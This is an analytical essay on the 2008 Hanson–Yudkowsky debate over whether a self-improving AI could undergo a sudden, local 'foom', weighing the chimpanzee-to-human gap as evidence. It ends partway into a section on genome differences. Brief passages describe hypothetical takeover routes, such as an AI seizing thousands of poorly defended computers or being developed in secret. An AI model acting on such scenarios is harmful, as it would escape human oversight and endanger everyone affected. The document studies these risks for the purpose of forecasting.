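# The chimpanzee-to-human jump as evidence for a sudden, local AI takeoff: the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

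## What were Hanson and Yudkowsky arguing about in 2008?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued, in a long series of blog posts, over whether a single artificial intelligence could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this likely enough to plan for, and Hanson thought the chance very small. No self-improving AI existed, so both argued largely from history, and they often returned to the emergence of humans, close relatives of the chimpanzee who took over the planet. Yudkowsky saw the gap between the two species as a hint that modest changes in a mind's design can enormously increase what it can do. Hanson attributed the human lead to culture, the knowledge that people pass on and add to, and he placed the rise of humans in a series of growth speedups that also includes farming and industry.

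Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and held a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had trained in physics and philosophy and had spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the organisation now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had founded in 2000. The two men shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, and both believed that two honest reasoners who know each other's opinions should not go on disagreeing. They therefore spent much of the debate looking for the source of their disagreement, and wrote at length about how anyone should forecast an event that has never happened.

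In June 2008, Hanson posted a forecast of the next great jump in economic growth, based on the earlier ones. Yudkowsky answered on 23 June with an essay that he described as a down payment on his views, and Hanson replied the same day. The main exchange began on 12 November, when Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to burst out and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse and hypertext in 1968. The team set out to build tools that would help it build better tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should be more believable than UberTool. Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart's mouse "flabbergasting", and the two posted almost daily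 until the middle of December, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

They debated again in June 2011, on stage at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. MIRI later gathered the posts, a transcript of the stage debate and some later essays into a free e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Haggstrom (2013), who reviewed the 730-page book on his blog, took its core topic to be how likely Yudkowsky's "intelligence explosion" is. The chronology on LessWrong, the discussion site that now hosts Yudkowsky's half of the exchange, also lists a 2014 post by Hanson.

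### Foom, and what would drive it

"Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for the event he and Hanson disputed. In "Recursive Self-Improvement", on 1 December, he predicted a "fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By "foom" he meant an AI far smarter than anything else around, able to quickly produce technical advances that would take humans decades, probably including machinery built molecule by molecule. An AI as smart as Einstein but without hands would not count. "Hard takeoff" refers to the speed of the same change, from modest to overwhelming ability within hours, days or weeks. Yudkowsky credited the idea to I. J. Good, the mathematician who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in which a smart mind makes itself smarter.

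Ten days later Yudkowsky loosened the time limit. In "What I Think, If Not Why" he wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century, and he regarded that whole range as narrow. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that the foom would still be local, and that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but has been done before. The change matters more than he allowed, because Hanson had earlier written that the trouble came from a takeoff much shorter than both one team's lead over another and the time others need to react. If the takeoff lasts two years, speed alone no longer creates that trouble, and rivals must also fail to notice or be unable to catch up.

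Yudkowsky observed that most critics of a fast, local takeoff objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". Hanson thought past trends gave reason to watch for a several-year transition to a world economy growing a hundred or a thousand times faster. But he expected a global takeoff, in which many projects and firms advance together by trading and copying, and he could not see how one project would leave all the others behind.

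Yudkowsky argued that recursive self-improvement would make one AI shoot ahead of the others. Suppose programmers ask an AI to devise a better method of storing and retrieving memories than the one it uses itself. If it succeeds, it can rewrite its own code to use the new method and take on the next problem with a better memory. That problem may be another part of its own design. He said human inventors have never redesigned their own brains this way. Science and writing changed what people know and how they find things out, but the brain's circuitry stayed roughly as natural selection had left it.

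He illustrated the difference with a bond. An investor who spends the interest every year accumulates money in a straight line:

y = m·t

where m is the yearly payment and t the time. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest has

dy/dt = m·y

with m now the rate of interest. The money grows in proportion to what has already piled up, and the solution is the exponential y = e^(m·t). Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could solve such equations for a real AI. He drew only a qualitative conclusion. Human progress already accelerates with brains held fixed; if the results also fed back into the brain, the process should either fizzle out or explode, and only a very particular law of diminishing returns would steer it between the two. Hanson's reply, on 7 December in "Wrapping Up", was that economies are full of loops in which one improvement speeds up another, and that these usually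 add up to steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A foom would need a loop much stronger than everything that damps it, and he had seen no evidence for one.

In the same post he reduced the dispute to architecture versus content. A system's architecture is its most important and least modular features, and its content is its small, modular ones. In a mind, content is roughly the facts and skills it can pick up piece by piece, and architecture is the general design it uses to pick them up. If AIs get better mostly by gathering content, and their makers share content and common standards, then the whole industry may grow very fast without any single project pulling far ahead of the rest. A local foom requires architecture to matter a great deal and one team to find many powerful architectural ideas in quick succession.

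Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million (2^20), which he thought was far too little for it to take over. He was comparing the AI's output with that of everyone in the world. He loosely put the world's population at 10^10, somewhat above the true figure, so the AI would have to be roughly ten billion times as capable as one person, which takes about 33 doublings. Yudkowsky did not accept headcounts as a measure of intelligence, arguing that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human. If he was right, Hanson's calculation sets the wrong threshold. But Hanson also raised an objection that did not depend on the calculation. He asked what evidence there was for a dense run of powerful architectural insights, and whether natural selection had ever stumbled on such things.

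### Seven agreements and two probabilities

The disagreement was narrower than the tone of some posts suggests. On 18 November, in "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed seven points on which he thought that he and Yudkowsky agreed:

1. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and deserved attention already.
2. There were two feasible routes to it: programmers could write it directly ("hand-coded" AI, resting on a few big insights and many little ones), or they could emulate a real human brain on a computer.
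3. It would more likely than not appear within a century, though the pace so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades.
4. Many people say silly things on the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite.
5. Mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies.
6. Long historical trends are suggestive of the future, but not strongly so.
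7. Some people should be working out how to make machine intelligence "friendly".

Hanson and Yudkowsky differed modestly over which route to AI would succeed first. Hanson expected brain emulation, which he guessed would take two to six decades, and Yudkowsky expected direct coding. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

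The second figure is Hanson's estimate of Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky's reply beneath the post, as the e-book prints it, discusses the origin of the idea and doesn't mention the number. Two weeks later he wrote that a fast, local rise was "likely" at some point in the development of AI, which sounds well above 10%. But that is a slightly different claim, since Hanson's odds cover only a rise that comes by one route to AI and without warning. The two percentages are best read as a rough sign that the men's estimates differed by at least a factor of ten.

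### How to forecast something new

Hanson attributed their disagreement to method. For years he had favoured the "outside view", which means forecasting something from the record of similar things and distrusting detailed stories about why this case will be different. The distinction between inside and outside views comes from work on risk-taking by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Hanson applied it to technology in 2005 in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, where he asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process that will produce an invention instead of looking at how long similar inventions have taken. In 2008 he applied it to machine intelligence, using past jumps in the growth of life and the economy as his record.

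Yudkowsky's answer, "The Weak Inside View", divides forecasting problems by what the forecaster knows. If every part behaves predictably, as with a moon rocket, forecasters can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before. If the problem is one of many similar ones and people are prone to optimism, the outside view, which predicts from similar past cases, works better. But when the causes themselves change, he argued, the outside view fails too, and people end up arguing over which past cases count as similar. He thought the best remaining option was the "weak inside view", which means picturing the causes at work and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions only where the support falls heavily on one side.

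Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Human engineers produced that trend, and their neurons all run at the same speed. If better-designed minds that think a million times faster replaced them, he argued, progress should speed up, though he would not say by how much or along what curve. He objected that extending the old trend past that change means extrapolating an output after replacing what produces it. He then asked how surprised Hanson would be if Hanson's series of growth jumps failed to continue. Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half.

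Hanson disliked the contrast between "surface" analogies and "deep" causes. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy" he gave the example of a hammer, whose weight and volume matter to someone packing a tool kit, whose conductivity matters to someone in a thunderstorm, and whose texture and colour matter to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. He argued that no feature is deep in itself and that the right simplification depends on the purpose. For the arrival of machine minds, he chose the simplifications economists use to study innovation and growth, because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky's notions of optimization were his own, and few others had tried applying them.

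In "Whence Your Abstractions?", Yudkowsky replied that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category nearly assumed Hanson's conclusion, and that the choice of category already rested on hidden assumptions about causes. He urged Hanson to "ask where the abstraction comes from". We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because we know what it does to nerves and muscles, and the second kind of reasoning can reach cases that nobody has observed. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he later called the problem "reference class tennis". One critic had classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had an alleged success rate of zero, while Hanson had classed it with growth speedups and reached a dramatic forecast.

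Yudkowsky was right that a forecaster needs some causal judgement to pick the comparison, but this does not show that his own method was safer. In June, Hanson had tried to draw testable predictions about the fossil record and economic history from Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky answered that the matter was too complicated for that, and Hanson replied that he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data to connect his abstractions to. A theory too loose to be tested against the historical record also gets little support from it.

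The rise of humans was a test case for both methods. Hanson needed it to be comparable with farming and industry, the other members of his series. Yudkowsky needed it to be a case where the source of progress itself changed, from natural selection to human thought, so that a forecaster who relied on earlier trends would have missed what came next. On 3 December Hanson advised readers to test new concepts on familiar cases before applying them to distant events. Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have handled the advent of human intelligence using only concepts that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job.

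The case also bore directly on the dispute over architecture and content. If a better brain design put humans ahead, then natural selection stumbled on a powerful architectural insight, and engineers might find more. If accumulated knowledge put humans ahead, the human record favours Hanson. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, notes on a later interview, lists evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains among the things that could change his mind.

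### The vote at Jane Street

By 2011 the disagreement centred on the architecture of thinking. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his account of their stage debate, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into that architecture are. Two of the six reasons he recorded Yudkowsky giving for large insights were that humans have completely dominated chimpanzees and that chimpanzees cannot work as scientists in human society.

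The debate's motion held that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world". It did not mention the rise of humans. Yudkowsky spoke for the motion and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson called this a "win" because the balance had moved his way, but twenty fewer people voted the second time, so the totals do not show that anyone changed sides. Hanson thought the result was probably weak evidence about him, since contrarians usually "win" such debates. In his earlier debate with Bryan Caplan, a vote of 42 to 10 against him had become 25 to 20.

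## What did Yudkowsky infer from the gap between chimpanzees and humans?

Yudkowsky never set out the argument from chimpanzees in one place. He made parts of it in his essay of June 2008, in a dialogue and several posts that November and December, and on stage in 2011. He also put the human case to two uses. He offered it as an example of a sudden jump in ability after a modest change in design, and as evidence that better minds do not become steeply harder to find as they improve. Assembled from the scattered passages, the argument about sudden jumps runs as follows:

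1. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only about five million years ago, and they still share most of their DNA. (Yudkowsky's figure was 95%.)
2. Throughout that time natural selection worked on the human line with roughly constant force.
3. The two species nevertheless differ enormously in what they can do.
4. So fairly small changes in the design of a mind can have very large effects on its abilities.
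5. What held for the designs that natural selection tried also holds for the designs that engineers will try.
6. So an advance in the design of an AI could produce a sudden, very large jump too.

Steps 1 to 3 are Yudkowsky's own, and he repeated them often. The argument depends on selection having stayed steady. If selection on the human line had suddenly become a thousand times stronger, the human mind would only show that a lot of searching produces a lot of improvement, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to say that a modest amount of searching had produced it. He wasn't entirely consistent on this point. On 24 November he wrote that natural selection did not speed up during the evolution of the hominids (humans and their extinct relatives). A week later he allowed that selection on brain proteins may have grown stronger over the last few million years, perhaps because of competition for mates.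 If it did, some of the human gain came from a harder search, which weakens the case for step 4.

He also put step 4 more cautiously than the list does, writing in "Hard Takeoff", posted on 2 December, that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, at which adding the last piece makes a mind far more powerful. He added that the comparison might not apply at all to AIs that programmers build.

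Yudkowsky never asserted step 5 as a general premise, so readers have to supply it themselves. Without it, the history of one family of apes implies nothing about software. He came closest when he suggested that the human jump might result from "a natural feature of the solution space", meaning a fact about which designs for minds work well. If so, engineers who explored the same designs would meet the same jump. He offered the conclusion about AI as a hypothetical illustration, and based his confidence in a foom mainly on recursive self-improvement, which played no part in the evolution of apes.

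### "95% as well"

Yudkowsky discussed chimpanzees most fully in *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue he posted in late November 2008. He imagined two observers who have watched the universe up to the dawn of humanity but have never seen an intelligence, including their own. They understand natural selection well enough to know that it needs hundreds of thousands of years to build a new adaptation with many working parts. The Believer predicts that brains equipped with language will design whole complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic had assumed the Believer meant that brains would be perhaps 50% faster than evolution.

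The Skeptic raises sensible objections. He says that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, that a hand axe is crude compared with a dividing cell, and that returns on better brains must diminish at some point. Brains also have no access to ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins, so hominids have nothing to build with, however clever they are. The Believer can only reply that the brains will think of a way, and the Skeptic accuses him of treating brains as magic fairy dust. The Believer's one precedent is the first replicator, the first thing that copied itself, which would have seemed just as absurd beforehand.

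The joke is that even the Believer's boldest prediction is far too timid. He predicts that in a billion years, when brains have evolved much further, they will design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade. Yudkowsky had already noted in his June essay, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, that a programmer can design a complex machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He used the ribosomes again at Jane Street in 2011, when a man in the audience asked how even a very fast mind could conquer the world if it had to build factories and dig mines at the usual slow pace. Yudkowsky replied that humans had bypassed the ribosomes and built factories of their own.

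The Skeptic then asks why only hominids should take off. He cites the law of comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's finding that two parties can gain from trade even when one is worse at everything, and concludes that hominids will trade ideas with chimpanzees. The Believer thinks explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution in return would be worth. The Skeptic disagrees because the two lines split only a few million years ago, they share 95% of their genome, and most of the evolution that produced one brain also produced the other. If hominids can trade ideas, he says, chimpanzees "will do it 95% as well".

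He assumes that performance rises smoothly with design, so that nearly the same brain gives nearly the same results. For chimpanzees we know this is false, at least if the result is science or engineering. The Believer suggests that brain complexity may bring "discontinuous returns", and when the Skeptic asks why, he offers five possibilities:

- **Compounding learning.** What a young animal has learned helps it to learn more, so a small difference in speed grows throughout childhood. Suppose that one learner's knowledge grows by 20% a year and another's by 30%. After fifteen years the slower learner has about 15 times what it started with, and the faster has about 51 times.
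- **Better abstraction.** Slightly better machinery for forming general ideas may produce ideas that let a mind skip over far more of the possible solutions to a problem.
- **Self-control.** A brain may reach the point where it can direct its own thinking, and the benefits then feed back on themselves.
- **A missing gear.** Thinking may have a threshold built into it as a problem, so that one absent part separates a mind that walks from a mind that flies.
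- **A steep slope.** The hominids may have started down a path on which many genetic changes in sequence each brought a large advantage, while the chimpanzees never started.

He adds that all five may be true at once and multiply one another. He doesn't know which are right. When the Skeptic finds all this hard to believe, the Believer admits that he sometimes finds it hard to believe too.

Which explanation is right matters for AI, because faster learning or better abstraction would help any mind, while a steep slope in the genetic landscape may be an accident of primate biology that doesn't apply to AI. In "Hard Takeoff" Yudkowsky added a sixth candidate, a change in motivation: perhaps our ancestors became more curious and used their existing brains in new ways. In that case, he would not expect AIs to show the same jump. He would expect them to be more effective at early stages than human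 evolution suggests, since a programmer can direct a mind toward useful problems from the start.

In the same post he gave up the literal version of the missing-gear idea. A machine can be missing a gear only if somebody designed the rest of it around that gear. Evolution has no designer, and each ancestor had to get by with the brain it had, so apes could not have carried a nearly finished thinking machine that was missing only its last part. If a final set of changes did produce a huge leap, he wrote, someone had to say what the changes were. He thought the brain's ability to model or control itself was an obvious candidate.

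A reader commenting on the dialogue asked how this was not a surface analogy. Yudkowsky replied, "It is," and added that if the analogy proved anything, the debate would have just ended. He said he meant it to counter absurdity bias, the tendency to dismiss a prediction because it sounds ridiculous. He wrote that AIs are not like humans and that their arrival will not be like the arrival of humans. He had chosen the analogy using knowledge that it did not contain.

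Other readers raised similar objections. One called the dialogue a brilliant parable for the possibility of radical change that had no bearing on its probability. Another remarked that the Believer has an easy time because he speaks just as humans appear. At almost any earlier moment in the hundreds of millions of years that animal brains had been evolving, the Skeptic's forecast would have been better, which is easy to forget in hindsight. A forecaster in 2008 did not know whether AI resembled the moment when humans appeared or one of those earlier moments.

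### Falling up the stairs

In his next post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (24 November), Yudkowsky tried to answer the Believer's question of why the human line underwent a whole series of improvements when its nearest relatives did not. He offered what he called an unoriginal guess, that one thing led to another. Apes that could model what others were thinking became better at modelling themselves. Self-modelling supported recursion, the ability to nest one thought inside another, and recursion made language possible. Language led to politics, politics rewarded those who could outwit their rivals, and then wit became attractive in a mate. He ended the list with "or something", because little can be learned from the fossil record about what happened in what order.

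Natural selection doesn't plan. Small variations arise on what already exists, and those that leave more offspring spread. Most successful changes open few new opportunities, but occasionally one makes the next useful change easier to reach, and that change makes the following one easier still. Yudkowsky called such a run of improvements a cascade, and wrote that "we fell up the stairs." During a cascade, a process that searches at a constant rate makes progress at a rising rate.

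In November 2008, Yudkowsky attributed the human lead over chimpanzees to "a whole bag of design improvements" and denied that any one optimization had produced it, though the argument is often simplified to say that a single small tweak turned apes into humans. The difference affects the lesson for AI. If one tweak was enough, a programmer might stumble on the equivalent in an afternoon. If it took a long sequence, the programmer must find many improvements, each of which has to make the next easier to reach. The human cascade ran for several million years and may have been gradual at every step, although Yudkowsky wrote that it resembles a discontinuity from a "zoomed-out perspective".

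But his own writing encouraged the simpler version. In "Hard Takeoff" he wrote that "a few final tweaks to the mind design" might turn a tolerable solution into an amazing one, and he left open whether the human case was a cascade or something closer to a last missing piece. He thought a cascade plausible because a few million years leave room for a lot of complex adaptation. In favor of a last missing piece, he noted that the gross anatomy of human and chimpanzee brains has not diverged very much, and that tools suddenly became sophisticated with the Cro-Magnons, early modern people in Europe, a few tens of thousands of years ago.

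He saw cascades in human history as well. Farming multiplied the number of people by perhaps a hundred, but he doubted that, without writing, a hundred times as many people produced a hundred times as much new thought. Settled harvests led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and the records to writing. Surpluses and cities also allowed some people to spend their lives thinking about one subject. He guessed that one such specialist added more to accumulated thought than a hundred farmers who occasionally wondered about the same thing.

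Yudkowsky also explained in the post why he expected engineers to do better than evolution. He imagined creatures that evolved arithmetic piecemeal. First they could add 5 to things, later they could add 6 to odd numbers, and eventually they had so many special cases that a general ability to add would give them no further advantage. Humans can grasp addition itself. Yudkowsky used the word "insight" for knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics, and he thought natural selection had almost nothing like it. The ribosome came nearest, since it could make a far wider range of proteins than the ones it first made. Evolution had produced the jump between apes and humans by blind search, without insight, so researchers with real insight into intelligence might get larger jumps.

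Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison had little support. He thought it very difficult to predict what will cascade, and he had "a sample size of one", from a process very unlike human thought. He also couldn't explain why the cascade began in one line of apes and no other. Without that explanation, nobody can tell whether designers of minds should expect to find a similar cascade or would be lucky to.

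### Fermi's reactor

Each step of a cascade differs from the one before. Yudkowsky also discussed cycles, in which the same process repeats, with its output becoming its next input. The cycle he chose as an example doesn't seem to change smoothly, although such a regular process should.

In 1942 physicists under Enrico Fermi stacked layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new splittings that one splitting causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, his team drew out a control rod a little at a time. After each pull the radiation rose and levelled off, until Fermi announced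 that the next pull would make it keep climbing. It did, and he let the pile run for 28 minutes at k = 1.0006, with the intensity doubling every two minutes.

If the reaction starts with N₀ splittings, then after n generations the number is

Nₙ = N₀ · kⁿ

and the table shows what that means for values of k slightly above and slightly below 1.

| Generations | k = 1.0006 | k = 0.9994 |
|---|---|---|
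| 10 | 1.006 times the start | 0.994 times the start |
| 1,000 | 1.8 times | 0.55 times |
| 10,000 | about 400 times | about 0.0025 times (0.25%) |

The two factors differ by about 0.12%, but after 10,000 generations one reaction is more than 160,000 times as large as the other. A person who reasoned that 57 layers must behave much like 56 would have made a dangerous mistake. The Skeptic makes the same mistake when he expects chimpanzees to do 95% as well as humans.

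Yudkowsky left the "inexact analogy" with self-improving AI as an exercise for the reader, "at least for now", though he had done part of it himself. He warned that an AI could not follow a smooth curve like the pile's, because a programmer can't apply the same improvement twice to the same line of code. But one could still ask how many further improvements each improvement leads to on average, and treat that number as the AI's k. With a k of 0.9994, a single improvement would lead to about 1,700 in all, since the total is 1/(1 − k), and then the process would stop. He thought something similar had happened to EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules. It improved some of them, the better rules produced a few more improvements, and then the improvements stopped. *Why AI may not foom*, which a LessWrong reader posted in 2013, lists the "supercritical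 nuclear chain reaction model" among the takeoff models of the debate.

The reactor illustrates how a smooth change in one quantity can turn a process that dies out into one that grows, but it is a poor illustration of fast growth. Just above the threshold, each generation of neutrons was only 0.06% larger than the last, so their number took more than 1,100 generations to double. If an AI's k creeps up past 1, its growth also starts slowly, and people have time to notice. A hard takeoff requires k to leap well past 1, or each round of improvement to be very short. In "Hard Takeoff" Yudkowsky described how a leap might happen: an AI that improves itself only slowly takes over thousands of poorly defended computers, which give it far more computing power for every later improvement. The evolution of apes provides no evidence about whether that would work.

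A reader named Tyrrell objected that Fermi had a precise theory and used it to predict the exact layer at which his atomic pile would go critical. In this debate, he thought, Hanson claimed to have an established theory with a definite prediction, while Yudkowsky gave only general warnings about surprises. Another commenter answered that the line Hanson drew through a few historical events was nothing like Fermi's calculation, but granted that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either and that the Fermi story was only an argument for plausibility.

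The reactor analogy can also apply directly to apes. Yudkowsky wrote on 1 December that human knowledge had fed on itself with k above 1 while brains stayed the same. If a population of apes loses knowledge faster than it adds to it, its k is below 1, and a slight improvement in the apes' brains might raise k above 1. That would explain how a small change in biology could produce an enormous change in results. It would also support much of Hanson's view, since the power would then come from the knowledge that accumulates afterwards.

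### The pace of hominid evolution

Yudkowsky also used human evolution to answer an objection to recursive self-improvement. The objection is that if each equal step up in intelligence takes ten times as much design work as the one before, an AI improving itself would soon reach a step that required more work than it could do, and stall. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he gave what he called the obvious answer. Natural selection had applied roughly constant optimization power (his term for the amount of search a process puts into finding better designs), and the hominid line does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each equal step.

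Yudkowsky reasoned that if evolution applied constant effort per year, steps that each required ten times more effort than the last would also take ten times longer. In "Recursive Self-Improvement" he pointed out that the passage from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the passage from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Nor did evolution produce brains like those of *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, within a few million years of the first neurons and then need 800 million more to reach ours. By his figures, the human brain is three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, is six times as large, which is far short of a hundredfold increase in computing power. He added that building a human brain does not seem to take a thousand times as many genes as building a chimpanzee's. He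 concluded that returns on the search for better brains had not diminished up to the human level, and had probably increased slightly.

This is his most careful use of the human case, because it doesn't depend on a sudden jump or a threshold. But saying that equal steps took roughly equal times requires a measure of intelligence that does not depend on time. *Habilis*, *erectus* and *sapiens* are names for groups of fossils, and nobody knows whether the differences in intelligence between them were equal. The record also covers only the range up to human intelligence, and only a lineage that reached it, since any creature able to ask about the search for intelligence must have ancestors in which the search succeeded.

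Brain size is also an awkward measure of intelligence, as Yudkowsky later made clearer. In *New report*, the 2013 post announcing his technical paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, he read the growth of hominid brains as evidence of rising returns in fitness, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved. He no longer took it as direct evidence of how much intelligence a larger brain provides. Selection enlarges a brain as long as the extra tissue adds more surviving offspring than its need for food takes away. If better wiring makes each additional gram more useful, brains will grow, but that growth is little evidence of how much intelligence each gram added. He had partly made this point in "Hard Takeoff", where he described modern brain size as the new equilibrium that followed improved "software".

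Yudkowsky thought recursion would add to all this because evolution had lacked it. In the June essay he separated the object level, the things that a process designs, from the meta level, the process that designs them. A cat is vastly more complicated than the rule of mutating, recombining and reproducing that built it, but cats do not change the rule, and they do not pass on what they learn. Humans do pass on what they learn, but they do not redesign their own brains. He called a process that its products leave unchanged a "protected" level. In the rare cases where a product improved the process that made it, as sexual reproduction improved evolution and writing and science improved human thought, a new epoch began in which everything went faster. He thought an AI that understood its own source code would have no protected level.

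So Yudkowsky expected AI to advance more abruptly than humans had. In "Hard Takeoff", he wrote that human intelligence was a break with the past "even without" recursive self-improvement, and even though evolution had to work slowly with brain tissue. Hominid brains grew about fivefold in around five million years, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He called such analogies "always fraught". A human may have little more raw mental power than a chimpanzee and merely waste less of it, in which case another sixfold increase in hardware would not produce a superhuman mind.

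Yudkowsky himself named a larger gap in his reasoning. He thought history nearly ruled out any path for a self-improving AI between stalling and exploding. But he allowed a "small conceivable loophole" in which designers who work by insight might take the easy gains first and then meet diminishing returns, where blind evolution had met increasing ones. The next day he compared this idea to a fairy tale, because its defenders would need returns to fall at just the right rate and would also have to explain why the easy gains ran out at or below the human level. That is a fair demand to make of anyone who predicts a smooth takeoff, but less fair to someone who merely doubts the explosion and needs only that returns fall, at whatever rate. In June Yudkowsky had described his whole comparison with Earth's history as "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

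### Chimpanzees as colleagues

Yudkowsky hedged less when he debated Hanson at Jane Street in 2011. In the transcript included in their e-book, he makes two arguments from chimpanzees against Hanson's view that a mind's power lies mostly in its content.

Yudkowsky began by explaining why people underrate brain architecture. If a piece of brain machinery needs ten genes, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) has all ten, so selection can hardly favour it. Complex machinery therefore evolves piece by piece, and each piece spreads through nearly the whole species before others come to depend on it. As a result, all healthy humans have the same basic design. The differences we notice among people are mostly in what they know, and we have to look at another species to see differences in design.

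Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have almost exactly the same brain areas as humans, though some are smaller. He argued that five million years was too short for major new machinery to evolve, and he compared human intelligence to the last layer of icing on a cake. Chimpanzees also know things that most humans don't, such as how to draw ants out of a nest with a stick. But having mostly the same architecture and more relevant content doesn't make them better than humans at any branch of science. Yudkowsky concluded that a mind missing a little of the human architecture is too limited to be an ally or a competitor. Humans, meanwhile, generate within hours the kind of content that natural selection took millions of years to build up.

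This argument cannot separate two possible reasons why wild chimpanzees don't do science. They have different brains from ours, and they have inherited none of the knowledge that humans have been collecting for tens of thousands of years. Hanson answered on stage that the ability to transmit culture was what had changed between chimpanzees and humans.

Yudkowsky's other argument deals with this better because it considers apes raised among humans, which holds the surroundings fixed. He described Kanzi, whom he called probably the world's smartest chimpanzee, though Kanzi was a bonobo, the chimpanzee's sister species. As an infant, Kanzi picked up human skills by watching researchers try to teach them to his mother. Yudkowsky found this amazing, but Kanzi did not become a scientist. "Why can't we raise chimps to be scientists?" Yudkowsky asked Hanson, who replied that most animals lack the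 social instincts to be domesticated. Asked whether chimpanzees would make good scientists if we could domesticate them, Hanson said that they could do many jobs, even in laboratories, which did not quite answer the question.

Yudkowsky described the pattern as a "one wrong number" curve. Dialling 90% of his telephone number correctly does not get you 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky, and 90% of a human does not get you 90% of a scientist. This answers the Skeptic's "95% as well" better than anything the Believer said. But Kanzi doesn't quite fit the analogy, because a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, whereas Kanzi learned a good deal that wild apes never do. His case suggests a steep curve with some partial success on the way up, which gives more warning than a step.

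Hanson asked how many more such changes there could be. Yudkowsky was not sure that a local takeoff needed many architectural insights and thought "one or two" might be enough. That is fewer than the collection of improvements he had described in 2008. Earlier in the same debate, he had guessed that people were about ten big insights short of understanding intelligence well enough to build it. The two estimates would be consistent if the last one or two insights carried a project past a threshold, but he didn't say so.

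Yudkowsky said he expected one project to cross the threshold of intelligence "in much the same way" as chimpanzees had crossed it and become humans, though he immediately added that this was bad evolutionary history. The claim concerns who gets the advantage as well as how large it is, and the comparison with apes supports it only if AI projects are as isolated from one another as species are. Yudkowsky thought they nearly were. He told the audience that AI projects in 2011 tended to rewrite their own code and use little of what other projects had learned, much as species don't exchange genes.

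## How small was the biological change from ape to human?

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the step from ape to human having been small. In *Surprised by Brains*, he quantified that step by saying, without a source, that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their genome. That figure was reasonable in 2008, but it does not measure how much the design of the brain changed.

### What the 95% measures

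The human and chimpanzee genomes are each a string of about three billion chemical letters, of four kinds. To compare them, biologists line up the stretches that match and count the differences. A single letter may differ, or one species may have a stretch that the other lacks (an insertion or deletion). Whole blocks can also run backwards (an inversion) or move to another place. Any percentage of "shared DNA" depends on which of these differences biologists count and how much of the two genomes lined up.

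The earliest estimates compared only sequences that code for proteins and found a difference of roughly 1%. According to *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression*, the idea that humans and chimpanzees are 99% identical persisted until 2005. The 95% figure probably comes from the geneticist Roy Britten, who in 2002 compared about 780,000 letters of chimpanzee DNA with the human sequence. Single letters differed at 1.4% of positions, and insertions and deletions added another 3.4%. The first draft of the whole chimpanzee genome, published in 2005, gave a similar result. *What makes us human* puts the difference at 35 million single letters (1.23%), plus insertions and deletions that cover roughly 90 million letters, about 3% of the genome.

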